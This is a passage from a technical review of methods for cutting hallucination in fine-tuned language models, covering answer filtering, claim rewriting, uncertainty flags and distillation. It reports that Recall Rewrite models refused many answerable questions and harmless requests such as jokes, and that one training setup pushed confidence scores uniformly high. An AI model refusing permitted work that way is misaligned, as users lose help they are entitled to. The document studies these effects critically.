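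Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B with 3,200 prompts from OASST1. The model trained on human answers averaged 21.1 correct and 26.8 false claims per biography, while the FLAME model averaged 19.9 and 19.5. The support rate rose from 44.7% to 49.5%. It also rose by about three points on another set of factual questions but didn't change on a third. A GPT-4 judge rated the two models about equally helpful on general instructions.

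The base model scored 53.1% when it saw example biographies in its prompt, higher than either fine-tuned model, but it also wrote less. Compared with that baseline, training on human answers added about 6 correct claims and 13 false ones to each biography, while FLAME added about 5 correct claims and 6 false ones.

FLAME also has a preference-training stage. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the whole method and reproduced the gain in accuracy, but they did not reproduce the finding that this gain came without a loss of helpfulness.

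The model's own answers contain mistakes, and fine-tuning on them trains the model to repeat those mistakes. Replacing the whole human answer also discards facts that the model knows but left out of its own answer.

### Selecting whole examples

Another option is to train on human answers, but only those familiar to the model. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) published an early version of this approach in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*. They had GPT-3.5 write a short text containing the knowledge each prompt required, plus three multiple-choice questions about it. If the base model got any question wrong, they discarded the example, replaced its answer with a refusal, or added the text to the prompt so that the model didn't have to recall the knowledge.

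With Llama 2 7B, all three treatments helped a little. On one set of prompts, each lowered the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to contain a false statement from 24.4% to about 21%. Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was less reliable with Pythia, a weaker model, and raised that model's rate from 58.0% to 65.5% on another set of prompts.

*NOVA*, the method that Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, propose, uses free answers instead of a quiz. The base model answers each prompt ten times, and the method combines two measurements:

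- **Consistency.** This is how tightly the ten answers cluster in the model's internal representations. A wide spread suggests that the model is guessing.
- **Agreement with the training answer.** A second model groups the ten answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. It then finds the group that best matches the training answer. The score is that group's share of the ten.

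Si and colleagues also rank the examples with a model trained to judge quality, average the two ranks, and keep the top 5% to 15%. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a dataset of about 52,000 prompts with GPT-4 answers, and tested it on 500 biographies. The table compares NOVA with Nuggets, a method that selects for quality alone. The last two columns are products of the published averages, so they are approximate.

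| Training data | Support rate | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 32.0 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Top 5% by Nuggets | 47.2 | 42.3 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| Top 5% by NOVA | 50.5 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

Nuggets, which ignores familiarity, achieves more than half of NOVA's 8.6-point gain. But when Si and colleagues removed the familiarity scores from NOVA and kept only its quality ranking, the support rate was only 43.7%. Familiarity therefore seems to add between 3 and 7 points. Nuggets produced more correct claims and more false claims than NOVA.

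Selecting by familiarity alone gave the highest support rate, 55.6%, but the instruction-following score fell from 64.6 to 48.6 out of 100. One likely reason is that two long answers rarely imply each other in full, so the ranking favors short, simple ones. That would be a serious problem for elaborate data, which is meant to teach the model to write long answers.

Researchers have tried similar selection in specialist fields. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025) filters out medical training examples that conflict with what the model has already learned, and reports better scores on medical questions and less hallucination. *KaFT* (2025) keeps such examples but gives them less weight in training.

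### Rewriting answers claim by claim

Selecting whole examples discards much good material, because most long answers mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. By the strictest reading of Becker and colleagues' data, only about a third of the answers in OASST1 contained no facts that Qwen 3 4B failed to recall. The researchers therefore developed two methods that edit answers instead of accepting or rejecting them whole.

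Evidence Rewrite, like FLAME, starts from the base model's own answer to a factual prompt. The model expands this answer to about twice the length, adding new facts. GPT-4o mini splits the result into claims, checks each against passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported ones. If too few claims are supported, the new answer is a refusal. This removes many of the errors that FLAME leaves in, but it still keeps correct guesses as if the model knew them.

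Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim in it:

1. GPT-5 mini lists everything a student would need to know to write the answer, including unstated conventions. It sets aside claims that require no particular knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions that should make sense on their own and not give the answer away.
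3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini compares each of the ten answers with the claim and labels it confirming, contradicting or unrelated. An answer that omits part of the claim without contradicting it counts as unrelated.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions have a confirming answer and at most two have a contradicting answer.
6. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims from the human answer with the smallest edits it can, or substitutes a refusal if too little is left.

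In symbols, let e_j and d_j be the numbers of confirming and contradicting answers to question j. The claim is known if

|{j : e_j ≥ 1}| ≥ 2 and |{j : d_j ≥ 1}| ≤ 2

Suppose a training answer contains the claim that the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1890. The questions and answers below are invented.

| Question | Two answers | Any confirming? | Any contradicting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Forth Bridge open? | 1890; 1890 | Yes | No |
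| When did the Forth Bridge come into use? | 1890; 1889 | Yes | Yes |
| Which year saw the Forth Bridge's opening ceremony? | 1883; 1883 | No | Yes |
| When did the Forth Bridge first carry trains in regular service? | "in Victorian times"; "in the 19th century" | No | No |
| What is the opening year of the Forth Bridge? | 1890; 1890 | Yes | No |

Three questions have a confirming answer and two have a contradicting one, so the claim stays. If one of the vague answers had been "1882", a third question would have had a contradicting answer and the claim would have been removed.

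The rule requires more than one confirmation because a badly written question can give away the answer. It allows a couple of contradictions because an ambiguous question can draw a reasonable answer that happens to conflict with the claim.

We can estimate roughly how strict this rule is if we assume that every answer either confirms or contradicts the claim, and that each confirms it with probability p, independently of the others. A question has no contradicting answers with probability p², and the claim passes if at least three of the five questions have none. The claim then passes 95% of the time when p is 0.9, 75% when it is 0.8, 48% when it is 0.7, and 10% when it is 0.5. In effect, the rule keeps claims that the model gets right more than about 70% of the time.

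Other thresholds would be just as defensible, but they give very different estimates of how much the same model knows. Requiring three questions with two confirming answers each lowers the share of claims classed as known to Qwen 3 4B from 79% to 54%.

### What the questions can miss

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition of knowledge but distinguishes it from storage. A model knows a fact if it usually answers four differently worded questions about it correctly, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. A model has stored a fact if it can supply the fact when shown the text that originally preceded it. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% but couldn't recall 25% to 33% unless they reasoned first.

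Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognize answers to reversed questions that they couldn't produce, so a claim that Recall Rewrite removes may still be somewhere in the weights. Recall is probably still the better test for choosing training answers, because a model writing a biography has to produce each fact, not just recognize it. Ghosal and colleagues also found that training on weakly stored facts does harm. The difference between recognizing and producing an answer is more of a problem for multiple-choice tests like Wan and colleagues'.

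In one example that Becker and colleagues published, a training answer states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 4B gave 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The rewriter therefore deleted the sentence, as intended, even though it was true.

Other deletions were mistakes. One deleted claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in three, each to a different question, so the claim failed. A nearly identical claim passed because its questions happened to reveal more of the answer. About 19% of the deleted claims had no contradicting answers but too few confirming ones, sometimes because the model's answers were slightly less specific than the claim.

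### The methods compared

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 OASST1 prompts using each method. They also included UNIT-cut, which drops the quarter of claims the base model is least certain about. They tested only the supervised stage of FLAME.

| Method | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Support rate, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Supported claims, WildHalu | Support rate, WildHalu |
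|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

FLAME did not improve on ordinary SFT on either benchmark. This contrasts with Lin and colleagues' result on a model 17 times the size, and the difference in size may explain why. A small model makes more mistakes in its own answers, so FLAME gives it worse training data. Evidence Rewrite starts with the same kind of answers but checks them, and its better scores fit this explanation.

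Only UNIT-cut raised the support rate on both benchmarks while keeping nearly all of the supported claims. Recall Rewrite had the highest support rates but refused half the biographies.

Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut also depends on how many refusals are in the training data. The full version turned 302 training answers into refusals. Becker and colleagues trained another model with the same filter and the same 3,165 informative answers, but only 100 refusals. That model refused 66 biographies, compared with 252 for the full version, and its support rate was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut's. It made 2,989 supported claims, while UNIT-cut made 5,043. On WildHalu, its support rate of 82.8% was still higher than UNIT-cut's, but it made about a quarter fewer supported claims.

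### How much of the gain comes from refusing?

Recall Rewrite scores 42 points higher than ordinary SFT in FActScore on biographies when refusals count as fully supported. Excluding its 252 refusals out of 500 responses lowers its score from 76.4% to 52.4% ((0.764 × 500 − 252) / 248), compared with 33.6% for ordinary SFT. About 19 of the 42 points therefore come from greater accuracy when the model answers, and about 23 come from scoring refusals as perfect.

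Even the 19 points flatter the method, because the model refused the hardest subjects. Becker and colleagues also report results for the 248 people whom both models described. The figures in the second row follow from subtracting those results from the totals:

| Test subjects | Ordinary SFT, claims per person | Recall Rewrite, claims per person |
|---|---|---|
| 248 people both models described | 14.7 true, 15.6 false | 10.3 true, 8.0 false |
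| 248 people only the ordinary model described | 5.7 true, 20.7 false | Refused |

Ordinary SFT was right 36% of the time overall, but 49% of the time on the people both models described. Recall Rewrite was right 56% of the time on those people. By this count, about 12 points of the 20-point overall gain come from avoiding difficult people and 8 from writing better biographies.

The 8 points don't seem to come only from imitating shorter training answers. Rewriting shortened those answers by about 11%, from 18.5 claims to 16.5, but the model's biographies of these 248 people shrank by 40%. On WildHalu, where the model knows more, its answers shrank by only 24%. The model appears to have learned to leave out details it is unsure of, though not very precisely, since it left out fewer than two false claims for every true one in these biographies.

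Refusing was a better trade-off, since it avoided between three and four false claims for each true one lost. For 224 of the people whom only the ordinary model described, less than 40% of what that model wrote was true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. The ordinary model wrote a mostly accurate biography of only one of the refused subjects, the Brazilian president Lula da Silva. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the developer values a correct claim.

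When the Recall Rewrite model does guess, its answers can still be mostly false. Asked about the Pokémon Glaceon, it made 6 true claims and 15 false ones, including that Glaceon has wings. The model trained with ordinary SFT made 15 true claims and 4 false ones.

### False refusals and lost abilities

On WildHalu, 8 of the 55 refusals were about subjects on which the ordinary model was mostly right. One of these subjects was Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, and evidence supported all 21 claims the ordinary model made about it.

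Becker and colleagues measured this more directly with UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in FalseQA rest on a false premise, those in NEC ask about invented concepts, and those in RefuNQ are ordinary questions with a real thing replaced by a nonexistent one. The rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall for refusals. Each cell gives the rate for ordinary SFT, then for Recall Rewrite.

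| Test | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

False refusals roughly doubled on all three tests. Becker and colleagues emphasize that Recall Rewrite has the best F1 score on each, but F1 doesn't count correct decisions to answer. The share of all questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or refuse rose by only 3 or 4 points on two of the tests and fell by about 2 on FalseQA. The model mostly refuses more often, and its choices about when to refuse improved only modestly.

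The effect spread to tasks that need no facts. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for writing such as jokes, poems and raps. These refusals account for its entire 3-point loss on the test. The rewritten training data probably caused them, since it replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal. Seven of the 302 training refusals replaced answers from which no claim had been removed, including the answer to a simple logic puzzle. Nearly a third replaced answers containing code. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the rewriter to refuse when it has nothing to remove, which should be easy.

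Other abilities changed little. The average score on tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction-following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The arithmetic score fell by 2.3 points, although the model didn't refuse any arithmetic questions. With only one training run per method, it is unclear whether that drop was due to chance.

### Cost and scale

Recall Rewrite cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, or about 1.3 cents per example. More than 60% of that went to writing the questions. The base model also had to produce roughly 400,000 short answers. At the same rate, fees for a million examples would be nearly $13,000, and part of the work has to be redone for each new base model. For a few thousand expert-written answers, the method would almost certainly cost much less than the answers themselves. Becker and colleagues say that large training sets would need a cheaper way of testing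 what the model knows.

A larger uncertainty is whether the results apply to elaborate data. OASST1 is small and crowd-written, nobody in this comparison tested answers written by specialists, and both factual benchmarks ask for a description of a single person or thing. Recall Rewrite also raised the support rate on biographies for a second small model, OLMo 3 7B, from 37.3% to 47.3%. But the model again refused to write about far more people (120 instead of 3) and made 30% fewer supported claims.

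The base model would probably know a smaller share of the claims in a specialist dataset, and the claims it didn't know would often be the details the developer had paid experts to provide. A method that deletes unknown claims would remove those details. If users need them, Becker and colleagues recommend supplying them through retrieval or further pre-training, and using fine-tuning to teach the form of the answer.

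## Can a model keep the detail and mark what it is unsure of?

Developers can train a model to give a detailed answer and then list the claims it is unsure of. In the most direct test of this idea, which used a method called UNIT-ref, the model listed false claims only slightly more often than true ones. UNIT-ref leaves the expert's answer intact and lists the claims the base model is least certain about at the end, while its companion method, UNIT-cut, deletes those claims. UNIT-ref builds on earlier work that taught models to refuse questions or express doubt.

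### From refusing to hedging

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) trained models to refuse questions beyond their parametric knowledge. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method as finding the questions that the model gets wrong, then fine-tuning it to answer those with a phrase like "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues found that the ability to refuse carried over to tasks outside the training data.

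A fair score for this ability has to count unnecessary refusals too. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) uses:

honesty = ½ × (prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness))

Prudence is roughly how often the model declines questions it can't answer. Over-conservativeness is how often it now declines questions it could answer before the training. A model that refuses every question scores 50%, as does one that never refuses.

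In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to recognize when the documents supplied with a question didn't contain the answer. Correct refusals rose from 58% to 84%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79% to 52%. The same kind of average, taken over these two rates, barely changed (68.8% before, 68.4% after), so the model had mostly become more willing to refuse. A second stage, which trained it to follow every instruction in a prompt, raised correct refusals to 93% and accuracy on answerable questions to 80%. But when the model had to answer first and then label the documents as sufficient or insufficient, the second stage lowered its detection of insufficient documents from 84% to 66%.

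Refusing a whole question is wasteful if the model knows half of a long answer. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead trained Llama 2 7B to state its confidence as it writes. They sampled many answers to each prompt and had another model summarize them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. They fine-tuned Llama on the summaries, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

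reward = log(probability that a reader gives to the correct answer)

The reader is another model, which sees the text and a related question. If the text leads the reader to assign a probability of 60% to the correct answer, the reward is −0.51. If the text confidently supports a wrong answer and the reader assigns only 5% to the correct one, the reward is −3.0. The model writing the text therefore does better to spread its confidence over several plausible answers than to commit fully to one.

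The resulting confidence statements were much better calibrated than those of models trained only for accuracy, meaning they more closely matched how often the answers were right. Individual statements can still mislead. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One car designer, the model expresses uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa.

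### Hedges that replace the claim

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to mark specific points of uncertainty within a long answer. They fact-checked the models' own answers and had GPT-4o rewrite some of the false claims as statements of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born." After fine-tuning the models on these answers, they trained them to favor answers that hedged false claims over answers that hedged true ones.

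The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, including the average number of claims per answer before and after training. LongFact is Wei and colleagues' set of questions on 38 topics. A hedge counts as justified if the model gave a wrong answer when asked about that fact directly.

| Test | Correct claims | False claims | Hedges after training | Justified hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 | 81% |
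| WildHalu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 | 62% |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 | 55% |

On biographies, the model avoided about four false claims for each correct one it lost. On LongFact, where it had made few errors to begin with, it lost more than two correct claims for each false one it avoided. Yang and colleagues conclude that their method largely preserves the information in an answer, but that conclusion depends on counting a hedge as information. A reader who sees "I am not sure when she was born" learns that a date is missing but has no date to check.

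### A confidence score for each claim

More recent work has continued in both directions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses knowledge-weighted fine-tuning to teach a model when to say "I don't know", and Huang, Feng and colleagues, in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, build abstention into the training objective. CURE, the method in Liu and Wang's *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about a question, then list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. A final step drops the claims below a chosen threshold and turns the rest into an answer that shows the scores.

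Liu and Wang found that they had to train confidence separately from accuracy. When they rewarded both together, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. As the model's accuracy improved, high confidence became the easy way to earn the reward. They therefore made pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence scores, and trained the model to prefer the one whose scores better matched the evidence. They then rewarded accuracy without letting that reward affect the confidence scores.

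AUROC measures the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. CURE's confidence scores reached an AUROC of 0.667 on the FactBench benchmark, compared with 0.541 for a score based on the original model's token probabilities. On biographies, CURE reached 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 from the original model's token probabilities. The biographies did become much more accurate after training, with the support rate rising from 45.7% to 65.9%.

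### UNIT-ref's rules

Most of these methods start from questions chosen to test honesty or from the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues wanted a method for developers who already have elaborate data and want to use all of it. UNIT-ref estimates the base model's uncertainty about each claim with claim-conditioned probability (CCP) and marks the most uncertain quarter, as UNIT-cut does. It then adds a section headed "reflection" after the original answer. The contents depend on the number of uncertain claims:

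- **None:** a statement that the model is confident in the accuracy of the information.
- **1 to 10:** a numbered list of the uncertain claims.
- **More than 10:** a statement that the model is not confident in most of the information, with no list.

The limit of 10 keeps the section short, but it doesn't suit the most elaborate answers. LIMA's answers average 44 claims. If a quarter of those are uncertain, that makes 11, which is over the limit, so the reader gets a general warning instead of a list.

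During training, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) asks for the reflection section. Examples that CCP can't assess, such as creative writing, keep their original answers, and their system prompt asks only for an answer.

### Does the model flag the right claims?

Wu and colleagues score the flags by balanced accuracy, which has the same structure as the honesty score above:

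balanced accuracy = ½ × (U_flagged / U + C_unflagged / C)

- U is the number of uncertain claims in the answer, and U_flagged is how many of them the model flags.
- C is the number of certain claims, and C_unflagged is how many of them it leaves alone.

Flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random all score 50% on average. A second version of the measure uses false and true claims in place of uncertain and certain ones. The first version tests whether the model can report its own uncertainty, and the second tests whether those reports help a reader find errors.

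An appendix to the paper prints the second formula with true and false claims swapped. If the researchers had calculated the scores that way, results above 50% would mean the model flagged true claims more often than false ones. The main text describes the measure correctly, so the swap is probably a misprint.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the same mixtures of LFRQA and LIMA as in the UNIT-cut experiment. These are the ranges across the models:

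| Balanced accuracy | Biographies | WildHalu |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging claims the model is uncertain about | 57–71% | 59–72% |
| Flagging false claims | 49–55% | 50–55% |
| Best possible CCP threshold for false claims | 58–66% | 57–64% |

The models learned to report their own uncertainty fairly well, but their uncertainty flags were barely better than chance at detecting false claims, averaging about 53.5% on biographies and 52% on WildHalu. One model trained on LIMA alone scored just below 50%.

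The last row helps explain why. To find the highest score possible with CCP, the researchers calculated CCP for every claim in the test answers and used the correct labels to choose the threshold that best separated true claims from false ones. Even then, the score passed 65% in only 3 of 36 cases. Much of the problem is therefore that uncertainty poorly predicts whether a claim is false.

This ceiling applies to CCP with a single threshold, so a better measure of uncertainty could raise it. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) proposes a measure based on questioning the model about its claims and comparing several of its answers, and reports better results than earlier measures on two long-answer datasets. CURE's scores suggest that raising the ceiling may be hard. If the confidence scores of true and false claims follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.67 corresponds to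 a best balanced accuracy of about 62%, which is no higher than many of the CCP ceilings.

UNIT-ref also keeps the expert's unfamiliar claims in the training answers, so the model still learns to make claims like them. When the researchers removed the reflection section and scored only the answers, they found no significant change in truthfulness or informativeness compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama trained on all of LFRQA, UNIT-ref lowered the support rate on biographies by 0.3 points, while UNIT-cut raised it by 20.4. The overall result averages over some large changes in both directions. Qwen trained on the same data lost 4.7 points of truthfulness and 11.5 of informativeness on biographies, so a developer can't assume that adding the section is harmless.

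### What a reader gains from flags at 54%

Suppose an answer has 10 true claims and 10 false ones, and the model flags five of the 20. A balanced accuracy of 54% means that the share of false claims it flags is 8 percentage points higher than the share of true ones, so on average it would flag 2.9 false claims and 2.1 true ones. The table compares this with random flagging and with flagging at 65% balanced accuracy, which is near the top of what CCP allows.

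| Balanced accuracy | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | False claims left unflagged | Share of unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 54% | 2.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 47% |
| 65% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 40% |

A reader who checks the five flagged claims finds 2.9 errors on average, compared with 2.5 from checking five claims at random. A reader who ignores the flagged claims instead would raise the share of true claims from 50% to 53%, but would lose about two true claims.

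The greater danger is that readers will assume unflagged claims are accurate, when nearly half of those in this answer are false. At 65%, the flags would be useful because four of the five flagged claims would be false, but most of the errors would still be unflagged.

### Letting the user choose a level of accuracy

*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user decide how to balance detail and factuality. In Factuality-Controlled Generation, the prompt includes a target support rate, such as 80%, and the model should give as much information as it can while staying at or above that rate. A student collecting ideas might ask for 60%, and a lawyer might ask for 100%.

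No existing dataset pairs questions with answers at different levels of accuracy, so they built one from the model's own biographies:

1. Mistral 7B writes a biography with no target.
2. GPT-4 splits it into atomic claims.
3. Mistral judges whether each claim is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is its confidence in the claim.
4. The method deletes claims one at a time, starting with the least confident, until the share supported by Wikipedia reaches the target.
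5. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a paragraph, keeping the original wording where it can.

Suppose a biography has six true claims and four false ones, and the target is for 80% of its claims to be supported. If the four claims with the lowest confidence are three false ones and a true one, deleting them leaves five true claims and one false one, or 83% supported. The biography loses a correct detail because the model was unsure of it. If the remaining false claim is the one the model is most confident in, deleting claims in order of confidence can't reach 100%, and the method creates no training example for that target. The training data therefore contain no examples of what to do when a target can't be met.

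Gong and colleagues repeated this for ten targets from 10% to 100%, which gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people. They then tested biographies of 183 other people. The table shows the percentage that met the target:

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
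| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Asking the original model for accuracy did nothing useful. Training helped, most clearly at the 100% target, but the model still missed that target more than three quarters of the time. At 80%, the gain over the original model was about five people, which could easily be chance.

The control also doesn't work as a user would expect. A biography with no errors meets the 80% target too, so at least 23.6% of the biographies requested at 100% met it, compared with 18.7% of those requested at 80%. A user who wanted 80% accuracy would have done better to ask for 100%, although the answers would probably have contained less information.

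It is harder to tell how much detail the training preserved, because the paper defines informativeness in two ways. In the introduction, it is the number of supported claims relative to the length of the answer, while in the metrics section it is the total number of claims, correct or not. By the first definition, an 80-word biography with eight true claims and no false ones is twice as informative as a 200-word biography with 10 true claims and 10 false ones. By the second, the longer biography is two and a half times as informative as the shorter one.

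The researchers report that at the same accuracy, the trained model gave more information than the original model with a target in its prompt, though they acknowledge that the gap isn't large. The evidence comes from one task, writing biographies, and one 7-billion-parameter model.

### Learning doubt from invented terms

The methods described so far need an estimate of what a particular model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid this by asking about invented terms, which no model could know. They collected 676 of these terms and checked that none appeared in three search engines or in Dolma, a large body of pre-training text. Some training questions mix a real term with an invented one, and the others use only real terms. One mixed question asks how negative publicity affects a company's reputation during an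 "information cascade flux". The training answer explains publicity, then states that the model has no information about the invented term.

This dataset, HypoTermInstruct, teaches the behavior UNIT-ref aims for, which is to give the familiar part in full and mark the rest. The researchers tested it with 400 pairs of fine-tuning runs, using 100 combinations of settings on each of four models (the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). Both runs in a pair used the same settings and 68,856 examples, but in one of them HypoTermInstruct replaced about 13% of the ordinary instruction data. The HypoTerm score in the table measures how often a model handles both real and invented terms correctly on held-out topics.

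| Median change (%) | HypoTerm score | FActScore | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama, chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma, chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The paired design makes it fairly certain that the gains in factual accuracy are real, but they are all below 1%. Gemma improved greatly on invented terms, but its biographies barely improved. It may have learned to recognize phrases that sound made up, which is easier than detecting that it lacks a fact about a real person, such as a birthplace. The safety scores of the two base models fell significantly, possibly because the new examples contain no refusals of harmful requests.

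The results on detail are more encouraging. Biographies changed in length by about 3% or less, so the small accuracy gains don't come from writing much less. On the HypoTerm benchmark, Gemma's answers became more than 40% longer, which the researchers attribute to fuller explanations of the real terms. Admissions of ignorance about real terms rose by less than 2%, and the models gave substantive answers more often, while Recall Rewrite roughly doubled false refusals.

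Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel argue that the models learned a general sense of their own limits, and their main example is a biography of the singer Liam Payne. The ordinary model made 49 claims, about 10% of them supported, and invented a film career for him. The model trained on HypoTermInstruct made only 12 claims, but 83% were supported, which works out to about twice as many supported claims in a shorter biography.

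But the example comes from the pair of runs with the largest difference in score, so it isn't typical. The second model also calls Payne an actor without any sign of doubt, and then stops. Its biography became more accurate because it left out the invented details, not because it marked them as uncertain.

### Do people use the flags?

When a model flags doubtful claims, the reader still has to decide what to do about each one. Checking claims is slow and can be expensive. UNIT-ref also puts its warnings after the answer, so the reader first sees the doubtful claims as plain statements.

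Available evidence suggests that people like moderate hedging. Yang and colleagues asked human raters to compare the original model's answers with those of models trained to hedge at different rates. The raters found answers from the model trained to hedge 20% of claims the most helpful, though slightly less fluent than the originals. They reported that the hedges marked important gaps, such as a missing birth date. At 60%, helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably. An accurate model might need to hedge that often on an obscure subject, so readers may prefer less hedging than the facts justify.

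People can also interpret stated confidence correctly. Band and colleagues had readers use a model's text to estimate the probability of possible answers to a question. The readers' estimates were better calibrated when the text included statements of confidence than when it came from a model trained only for accuracy. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the experiment shows that they can understand a statement like "75% confident", not how much weight they would give it in ordinary use.

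Neither study measured whether people look up the claims a model marks as doubtful, or whether they become less careful with the others. CURE's threshold removes doubtful claims before the reader sees them, which leaves less to look up. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a stricter one removes more correct claims along with the false ones.

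## Can a different training procedure protect existing knowledge?

Changing how a model learns from expert answers can prevent most factual forgetting, even if the answers are left unedited. It is much less clear whether this also stops a model from inventing details in long answers, because most of the tests use short questions.

### Training only the attention layers

A typical language model has both attention layers and feed-forward layers. The feed-forward layers process each word separately and store many of the model's facts. Kaplan and colleagues tried freezing these layers, so that training could change only the attention layers.

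The researchers used the small model and the data from their main forgetting experiment, in which half the training facts were new and the test covered other known facts.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All (ordinary SFT) | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
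| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

With attention-only training, the model learned to answer in the required format and kept nearly all of its old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones.

Freezing layers seems to protect existing knowledge because the model learns fewer of the new facts, whichever layers the developer chooses. The researchers also tried training only parts of the feed-forward layers. In one case the model learned 9% of the new facts and answered 92% of the held-out questions correctly, and in another it learned 24% and answered 88% correctly. These results lie close to a straight line on which held-out accuracy falls by about 1.6 points for every extra 10% of the new facts learned.

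The evidence is less clear for larger models. In an appendix on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that training a single matrix within the attention block prevented forgetting, but training the whole block did not. But in the detailed results they cite, which appear to come from the small model, training the whole block did slightly better than training any single matrix. A developer using this method on a larger model should check how many new facts the model has learned.

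### Penalizing drift from an earlier copy

A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts needs a different remedy. Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving too far from its own earlier predictions. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format. They then save a frozen copy, called the teacher, and continue training on all the facts with the loss

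L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ; θ_i)

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² × KL( softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_model/τ) )

- θ is the weights of the model in training, and θ_i is the weights of the teacher, saved after i epochs.
- L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the training answer.
- z is the list of raw scores for every possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
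- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.
- τ, the temperature, is 0.5 here. A value below 1 makes the penalty concentrate on the most probable tokens.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers used 1.

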